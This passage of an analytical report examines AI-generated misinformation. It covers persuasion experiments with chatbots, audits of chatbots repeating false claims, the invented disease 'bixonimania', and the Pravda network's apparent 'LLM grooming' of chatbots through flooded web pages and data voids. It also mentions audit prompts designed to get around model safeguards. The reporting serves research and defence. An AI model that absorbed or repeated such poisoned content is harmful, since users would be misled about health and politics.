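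People can act on false beliefs about health and money sooner than on other false beliefs, because someone who believes in a fake cure can buy it the same day. In *False and Misleading Information*, a review commissioned by the British government, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite preventable deaths from false health claims and financial losses from fraud. They also caution that researchers struggle to prove what caused such harms, and that people are generally hard to persuade of something that conflicts with their existing beliefs.

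Most experiments measure only belief and willingness to share. *A Systematic Review*, which covers 24 journal articles on AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, found relatively little research on wider social effects. People who say in a survey that they would share something may also not do so in practice, since a foolish post may embarrass them in a way that a survey answer would not.

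Recognising AI-generated content is different from deciding whether to believe it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, therefore had 1,054 participants judge on separate scales whether a person or a machine had written a news article and whether the news was legitimate or fake. A reader may correctly guess that a machine wrote an accurate weather report and still believe it, or mistake a machine's fabricated story for a journalist's and still reject it. Evidence that people can't distinguish AI text from human text therefore doesn't show that AI text deceives them about the facts.

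### Trends in text and video

The broadest evidence on belief comes from a meta-analysis that IPIE published in 2026. It pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. People in more recent studies rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than people in older studies did, but they were more sceptical of false images and video, including deepfakes.

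Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with IPIE, write that readers now often find false AI-generated text more convincing than the truth. They don't say how large this advantage is or how fast it has grown. The effect sizes they do give, 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, are for corrections that people see before a falsehood. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings are spread.)

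A trend toward higher ratings across studies also doesn't show that readers have become more trusting. An experiment from 2020 and one from 2025 used different models, topics and participants, and the newer models probably wrote better. If so, readers with the same habits would have rated the newer text higher.

Improving technology should also have made images and video more credible, so the fall in credibility suggests that growing public suspicion outweighed the improvement. Valenzuela and Herasimenka say that seven-fingered hands and "Shrimp Jesus", a crude AI image that became a joke, taught people to doubt what they see. But newer generators make such obvious mistakes less often. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while the technology changes in months, so the fakes in these experiments were probably less convincing than those that circulated during the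 Iran war. Araud's mistake is only one case, but it shows that a recent video can still fool someone who knows the region well.

The experiments come overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe, and most took place in controlled conditions, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants who have to rate a story's accuracy will probably think about it harder than people scrolling through a feed, but they also have to read stories that those people might have skipped. Most of the studies tested fixed passages of text, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka think these studies may understate the danger because chatbots seem to be more persuasive than static text.

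### Headlines in 27 countries

If AI made falsehoods more convincing, people should believe AI-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) tested this in a survey across 27 European countries. Each participant saw eight short headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine. AI had generated four of them and people had written the other four, and half of the eight were fake. Participants rated how true each headline seemed and how willing they would be to share it.

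Participants consistently judged the fake headlines to be less accurate than the real ones and were less willing to share them. Whether a human or an AI had written a headline made minimal difference. Judgements varied more systematically with participants' country, ideology, trust and tendency to think reflectively.

Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online?*, a news report on the study, is more alarming. It says that the survey's 27,000 participants perceived nearly half of the AI-generated headlines as real, slightly more than for the human-written ones. But half of the headlines were real. If the figure covers all the AI-generated headlines, readers who judged every headline correctly would have produced about the same result. Finding out how many people were fooled would require the figure for the fake headlines alone.

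The result suggests that a falsehood gains little credibility just because a machine wrote it. But it applies to short headlines, which give a model little room to add invented quotations, technical language or plausible references. Participants had also heard about the war for years, so they had some basis for judging the claims. A long article about an unfamiliar disease would be harder to judge.

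### Why conversation persuades more

A chatbot can respond to a reader's particular doubts, which an article can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much difference conversation makes. The study, published in *Science*, was led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, then rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

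Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 points (41 percent) more than reading its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). A message therefore moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by a little over 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which would be about 4 points.

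Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to the amount of information the models supplied. They gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructing them to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

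If that explanation is right, conversation may owe some of its advantage to its length. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read a 200-word message in about one minute. A longer article with as many claims as the conversations might close part of the gap, although many people would stop reading before the end. Comparing conversations with a short message can't separate the effect of answering people's objections from the effect of holding their attention for longer.

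Personal information about the participants made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Even models without this information could respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the result shows only that a personal profile adds little beyond that.

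### The cost in accuracy

The same study used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

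Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent would be inaccurate, while the average condition produced 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

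This trade-off doesn't mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More plausibly, models run out of accurate material when they try to supply many facts. Users would still read the resulting falsehoods, even if they were only a by-product of persuasion.

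One of the training methods resembled the training on human ratings that can make chatbots sycophantic. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o. Across the open models, the method lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 points. Someone could therefore make a persuasive chatbot from a small open model and avoid the safeguards that companies build into the largest ones.

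These experiments measured political opinions, such as support for a policy, not whether participants believed the inaccurate claims. Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points, is more direct evidence that a chatbot can convince people of a falsehood. In both cases, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

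A ten-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how much other forms of persuasion change people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two American experiments that tested seven models on 19,145 people. The issues were whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

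Conversations with the chatbots raised support for the tuition fee policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against the increase, the figures were 13.6 and about 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study.

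The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but did not compare them with an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The models followed the instruction to persuade in almost every conversation. In one, Claude declined and discussed both sides.

The chatbots' advantage over the advertisements is not decisive. In the experiment with the videos, a typical conversation ran to seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words. An advertisement achieved two-thirds of the effect in under a minute, so it may have been more persuasive for the time it took. A campaign can also show an advertisement to someone who is waiting for another video to start, but it can't easily make that person discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

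The advertisement also shows how far laboratory effects can exceed those in real campaigns. Few campaign managers would expect a single video to change the views of one viewer in seven. Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in an analysis that Simon and Altay cite, and their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Candidate choice may be harder to change than support for a policy, because people's party loyalties are often firmer than their opinions on tuition fees. But the gap is so large that the chatbots' effects would probably shrink outside the laboratory too.

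An experiment on support for candidates found a smaller shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported on conversations with chatbots that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) says that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

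Chen, Kalla and Le also cast doubt on the idea that facts are what persuade people. They told the chatbots to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the British study. This made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions did not change more in conversations that cited more sources and numbers. They did change more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who already seems persuaded. Both studies found that conversation can change political opinions, but the reason remains unclear.

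### The sceptical argument

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. It addressed the claims that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Misinformation was already plentiful and free online, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it, and a small, very active group consumed most. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous can already find more articles than they could read, so another thousand would make little difference. People also have limited attention, which AI does not increase.

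The 2024 elections fitted this argument fairly well. Despite predictions of an AI-driven catastrophe, Simon and Altay concluded in their 2025 update that AI had much less influence than traditional factors, including politicians' willingness to lie. Nobody can observe how those elections would have gone without AI, so it may have had a small effect, but a large one should have been hard to miss in so many countries.

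The argument works less well for breaking news. In the first hours after an attack, millions of people want to see footage that may not exist yet. They are looking for news, not misinformation, but a fake can meet that demand. AI fakes of the Iran war drew hundreds of millions of views. Without AI, older kinds of fake might have met the demand for footage of a generic explosion, but there was no old footage of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire.

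Demand also matters less when a platform chooses what people see. Baird and colleagues identify recommendation algorithms that favour engaging posts as one reason falsehoods spread. Another is the "illusory truth" effect, in which people find a statement more accurate after seeing it repeatedly. A producer who can generate 50 versions of a claim has more chances to show it to the same person, even if that person never looked for it.

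Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that Photoshop had made convincing fakes possible for decades, and that people who spread misinformation often didn't bother to make it polished. They also argued that the proportion of reliable to false news matters. Suppose a person reads 100 news stories, of which 98 are reliable and two are false. If AI makes the reliable stories slightly more appealing, for instance by helping journalists write more clearly, the appeal of the false ones would have to rise 49 times as much to cancel out the improvement. They put the required ratio at between 20 and 100.

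The main weakness of this calculation is that it gives every belief equal weight. One false belief about a cancer treatment can do more harm than dozens of true beliefs about football can do good. The average also doesn't show that the proportions are quite different for the small group of people who read misinformation constantly.

Evidence since 2023 on quality is mixed. Stefkovics and Gere found that AI-written headlines were about as believable as human ones, which supports the sceptics. IPIE's finding that AI text has become more credible counts against them, at least for text, but it is hard to say by how much without a figure for the trend.

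The sceptics' claim about personalisation has held up best. They predicted that tailoring messages to individuals would add little, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found an average gain of less than half a point. One reason they gave, that models had no direct information about their users, is weaker now that many chatbots store a user profile or remember earlier conversations. The British study supports their conclusion better, because its models had personal information and it still barely helped.

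Their more general claim, that persuasion is so difficult that AI would hardly make a difference, has lost support. In experiments, a conversation of less than ten minutes can move opinions by several points, and some of the change lasts for at least a month. How often such conversations happen outside experiments is uncertain, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people will voluntarily keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot.

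About a third of British chatbot users asked chatbots political questions around the 2024 election. Those chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone, but Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone might gain control of an assistant people already consult and use it for propaganda. That person would not need to find an audience, which Simon, Altay and Mercier considered a greater obstacle than the cost of making content.

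Their argument also relies mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, as they acknowledge. Where people have few reliable sources, new falsehoods face less competition from them. Stefkovics and Gere's experiment covered 27 countries, all in Europe, so it provides little evidence about such places.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Fakes can also cause harm by giving people an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Politicians were trying to benefit from it well before ChatGPT. In 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos". The same year, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

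Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether this works in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters.

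In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the politician making the remarks, while others read about them. The table shows how much the false denial raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard to know what's true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
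| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Politicians clearly benefited from falsely calling a scandal misinformation when it was reported in text. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal opposed the politician when the politician did not respond, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician made the false claims. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising.

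Schiff and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that AI is responsible for the liar's dividend. A simple denial that didn't mention misinformation worked about as well as calling the story fake. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so convincing fakes may have added little. This agrees with Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that the dividend depends less on technology than on partisanship and how much people already trust the politician.

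The lies also didn't consistently make people doubt the scandal. Some participants may have accepted that the politician said the words and still welcomed a reason to forgive him, especially one that blamed the other party. That would be a problem for political accountability, but it is different from being unable to recognise the truth. The lies generally didn't reduce trust in the media either.

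In most of these tests, politicians' false denials did not work against video, but that may be changing. The experiments took place in February 2021 and November 2022, before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a description. Between the two, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent. Blaming opponents had no significant effect against video in the first experiment but a modest one in the second. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows. The change could also be due to partisan feelings, which were high after the American election that preceded the 2022 experiment. If people have since become more doubtful of video, as IPIE's results suggest, a politician caught on camera today might have more success with the same lie.

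### Doubting true news

Warnings about AI fakes can make people reject true news as well as false news. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin and Pantazi showed participants videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants were more likely to call online news false, but no better at distinguishing true stories from false ones.

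A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a reader sees ten true stories and ten false ones, and marks three of the true stories and six of the false ones as false. After a warning, those numbers rise to four and seven. She has caught one more falsehood but also rejected one more true story, because she has become more suspicious of everything.

Labels can have a similar effect. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, summarised by the publication Indicator, the label "generated by AI" made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The label lowered ratings by only 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label marking a headline as false. In a smaller experiment, with a little over 400 people, disclosing that AI had been involved made correct scientific information less credible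 and misinformation more credible, according to The Debrief. Researchers would need to repeat this experiment before drawing much from it, since the larger study found that the label lowered belief in falsehoods too.

Even a small rise in general suspicion can do harm, because most of the news people see is true. If a warning made the reader with 98 reliable stories and two false ones 5 percentage points less likely to believe each story, she would on average reject about five more true stories and only 0.1 more false ones. The sceptics' argument about proportions is therefore a reason to worry more about indiscriminate distrust, as well as less about the fakes themselves. In a feed where half of the clips are fabricated, as might happen in the first hours of a war, the same warning would remove as many false beliefs as true ones.

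## How fabricated content returns through chatbots' answers

A false article that no human opens can still mislead people if a chatbot uses it to answer their questions. Premise 5 is that fabricated content returns to users in this way. If it does, propagandists no longer have to find an audience, which sceptics consider their biggest obstacle, because someone who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to pay attention to the answer.

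### Two routes into an answer

A false page can reach an answer through training data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has been copying web pages since 2007, as Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* explains. They filter this text, but a false page that looks credible may get through. A model may then learn the claim, especially if many pages repeat it, without any record of where it came from. This route is slow because a page can only influence models trained after the archive copies it. The effect is also hard to reverse, because deleting the page doesn't change models already trained on it.

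Fabricated content can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through live web search than through training data, because the chatbot retrieves pages when the user asks. A false page can affect answers within hours of publication, and it stops affecting them when the site removes it or the search engine ranks it lower.

Chatbots are most likely to repeat fabricated content when they encounter a data void, a topic on which a search finds few reliable pages, so that unreliable ones fill the results. Researchers first used the term for search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web, and two of its test questions illustrate the problem. Suppose a chatbot uses the ten pages that best match a question, and a propagandist has published 20 pages on each topic. If a user asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine,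 few of the propagandist's pages will reach the top ten, because they compete with thousands of news reports. If the user asks whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, the propagandist's pages may be the only ones that mention the claim, and they could fill all ten places.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into a language model. She invented the word "bixonimania" and described it as a condition that turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The word was a perfect data void because nobody had written about it before, so there was nothing on the web to contradict her description.

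In early 2024 Osmanović Thunström's team put out two blog posts and two fake studies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The studies went on a preprint server, which hosts papers before other scientists have reviewed them. She gave the papers an imaginary author and university because she expected AI systems to favour academic sources. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

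The studies contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser". One study, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. But its abstract is sober, with significance levels and a call for further research. The main clues in the abstract are a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres for "blue" light, which is actually green to red, and a reference to skin types "Q and Z", on a scale that runs from I to VI. A system that retrieved only the abstract would have missed most of the clues.

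The dates suggest that the chatbots found the material through live search, although Osmanović Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data. The server posted that study on 6 May 2024, so the answers from April must have relied on the blog posts or perhaps on the other study. Developers also tend to stop collecting training text months before releasing a model, so few models available in April could have learned a word from earlier that year.

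Some of the false answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which only someone who had already heard of it would do. Others came from questions a real patient might ask about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanović Thunström told Scientific American that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Most people who asked about sore eyes would therefore not have been told about it.

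Other researchers later cited one of the fake studies in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The server withdrew the study by Izgubljenovic and colleagues only on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. By then journalists had begun to write about the hoax, and bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, so a chatbot that searches for the word will find many pages explaining that the disease is fake.

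The bixonimania case shows that a handful of pages can be enough for chatbots to repeat a falsehood when nothing contradicts it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the accounts of the experiment don't include how many questions were asked or how many answers left bixonimania out. Unlike bixonimania, falsehoods outside experiments usually concern people, places or illnesses that reliable sources have covered.

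### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger source of false pages. It consists of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites copy and translate all their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

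In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). It called this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models will pick them up. A month later NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33 percent of their answers. According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard described the infiltration as deliberate.

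John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). The remark is some direct evidence of intent, since it shows that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had thought of the tactic, but it doesn't show that the network's operators built the network for this purpose or that the tactic works.

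Alyukov and colleagues, from the universities of Manchester and Bern, tested whether chatbots repeat false claims and cite Pravda sites. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times per chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to support the falsehood.

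Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The sites appeared in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. NewsGuard's more obscure questions led to 14 citations in 160 answers, and questions that copied very specific details from Pravda stories led to 20 citations in another 160. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than manipulation does.

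The researchers' figures complicate this conclusion. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda sites, Grok cited them six times, and Copilot made the other 28 citations in its 104 answers. All four chatbots were asked the same questions, so they faced the same shortage of good coverage. A data void seems to do damage only if the chatbot's search system fills it with such sites. Gemini also gave about 14 of the 21 false answers without citing Pravda. Those answers must have had another origin, such as other websites, training data or hallucination, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

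The two explanations also conflict less than they appear to. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates everything. But an operator publishing 10,000 articles a day doesn't need to know where the voids are, because the articles will fill some of them by chance. The operators could be targeting chatbots deliberately and succeeding only where reliable coverage is thin. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes the suspected tactic as grooming that targets data voids.

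Riddle Russia reports that the same investigation supports the conclusion from Manchester and Bern, because the topic of a question strongly affected how often chatbots cited pro-Kremlin sources. But the chatbots cited such sources more often on NATO and the prospects for peace talks than on Ukrainian refugees. Both NATO and the peace talks get plenty of news coverage, so a shortage of reliable pages can't be the whole explanation. Russian outlets may write more about these two topics, and a chatbot may have good reason to cite a Russian outlet when asked what Moscow wants.

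Much of the gap between 33 percent and 5 percent comes from differences in the questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own questions were all neutral, unlike many that users ask, and each asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have encouraged the chatbots to check the claims.

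Pravda's material can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) audited six commercial chatbots and found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. A claim that enters a Wikipedia article could therefore appear in a chatbot's answer without any visible connection to Russia.

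### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims from many sources, on topics including politics, health and companies. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes the three kinds of prompt NewsGuard uses. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without taking a position, a leading prompt assumes that the claim is true, and a malicious prompt is meant to get around the model's safeguards. The table shows the results of three audits, in percent of answers. The June figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the others from The Decoder. The shares of debunks for August 2024 and August 2025 were calculated by subtracting the other shares from 100 percent.

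| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The reported rate of false answers nearly doubled in a year, but debunks also increased, because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. Excluding refusals, the false share of answers rose from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent, which is a substantial increase but well short of double. Whether users were worse off overall depends on what they did after a refusal, since those who gave up avoided the falsehood but those who turned to social media may have found it there.

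NewsGuard blames live web search, which most of the chatbots gained during that year. In one example that supports this, it asked ten chatbots in August 2025 whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had made this up and the Pravda network had spread it. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts as its evidence. After the March report, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly but began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. However, over the same period companies also changed their models and their rules on when to refuse to answer. To separate these causes, NewsGuard would have had to ask the same models the same questions with search switched off.

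The 35 percent average doesn't measure how often chatbots err in everyday use. NewsGuard asks only about claims it knows to be false and in circulation, whereas most people ask chatbots about recipes, homework or code. The average also weights malicious prompts the same as neutral ones. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in response to 10 percent of neutral prompts, 30 percent of leading ones and 65 percent of malicious ones. Its average would be 35 percent, but it would mislead people who asked neutral questions only 10 percent of the time. A person who writes a malicious prompt usually wants the falsehood and knows what it is, so the results from malicious prompts are better evidence for premise 3, about producing false content, than for premise 5.

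The rankings of individual chatbots are even less reliable. In August 2025, Claude had the lowest rate of false answers, at 10 percent, followed by Gemini at 16.67 percent, while Inflection's chatbot had the highest, at 56.67 percent. All the published rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot answered 30 prompts, as in June. If so, Claude gave three false answers and Gemini five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between Claude's three and Inflection's 17 is much harder to explain by chance. The average also gives Inflection's chatbot the same weight as ChatGPT, which has far more users.

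### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (30 August 2026) compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use, which none of the figures above does. With NewsGuard's help, the researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each, and left out malicious prompts. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States, all with web access, and to four search engines.

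The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. All six chatbots rejected the claim, and Gemini attributed it to a Russian disinformation campaign. This result is notable for premise 5 because half of the questions were leading and the false stories were recent.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did only some of these things as muddled. For example, Meta AI told a user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report, and pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating it. The answer did mention that Meta AI couldn't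 find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often, even though this standard favours search engines. A page with nine false links and one fact-check would pass, but the reader would still have to find the fact-check and believe it.

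The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines, so their better results don't seem to come from better sources. They were sometimes better at judging those sites. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude, however, cited such sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. The sources may have contributed to those failures, or Claude may have cited them because it could find little else.

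AI summaries, which appear above the links in search results, failed to debunk false stories more often than the links did. The summaries still debunked most of the stories overall, but Google's usually succeeded while Bing's usually failed. Google produced summaries for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result rests on 14 answers at most. People encounter these summaries without choosing to consult an AI system, and Google's users can't turn them off.

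The three-quarters does not show an improvement on the 65 percent of August 2025, because NPR's test had no malicious prompts and left out several of the weaker chatbots, including Inflection's and Perplexity. It was also in English. NewsGuard reported that when it asked about the Taiwanese petition in Mandarin in 2026, Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net to support the false figure. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. Chinese chatbots also performed worse on Chinese propaganda. In August 2026, NewsGuard found that seven of them failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, as Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports.

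Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection is a fair reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate, but it applies equally to the questions that Google's products answered correctly.

### Fact-checkers' questions

From February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact tested several AI models on claims they were fact-checking. They asked a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact-check, and again afterwards. In results from August 2026, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. It didn't give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated.

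Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models did the same with an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and described genuine footage of a market fire in 2020 as AI-generated. A politician caught on camera could use an answer like this to deny that the footage is real.

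New images, like obscure claims, are hard for chatbots to check because, in the first hours after a fake appears, the only pages about it may be the posts that spread it. Chatbots are also poor at judging from an image alone whether it is real. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images they created* summarises cases from the news agency AFP in which chatbots said that fakes they had generated were real.

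OpenAI and Google both disputed the test. Full Fact used the companies' developer channels, which can behave differently from the public apps, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, so a model may have judged the surrounding text instead of the picture. After Full Fact contacted it, Google retested the claims on its public website and said that Gemini "consistently debunked" them, but fact-checks of those claims were already online by then.

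The second round of questions gives a rough idea of what happens when someone fills a data void. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact-check was available. Grok corrected its answer about an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances and cited Full Fact's article. Other errors remained, and two Gemini models still described the Artemis image as real. Other news coverage may have appeared between the two rounds, so the fact-checks may not explain all the corrections.

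Chatbots did better on established topics in a later audit, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. Common errors were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Official pages cover all of these subjects, so fabricated pages have little chance to dominate.

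### The loop with sycophancy

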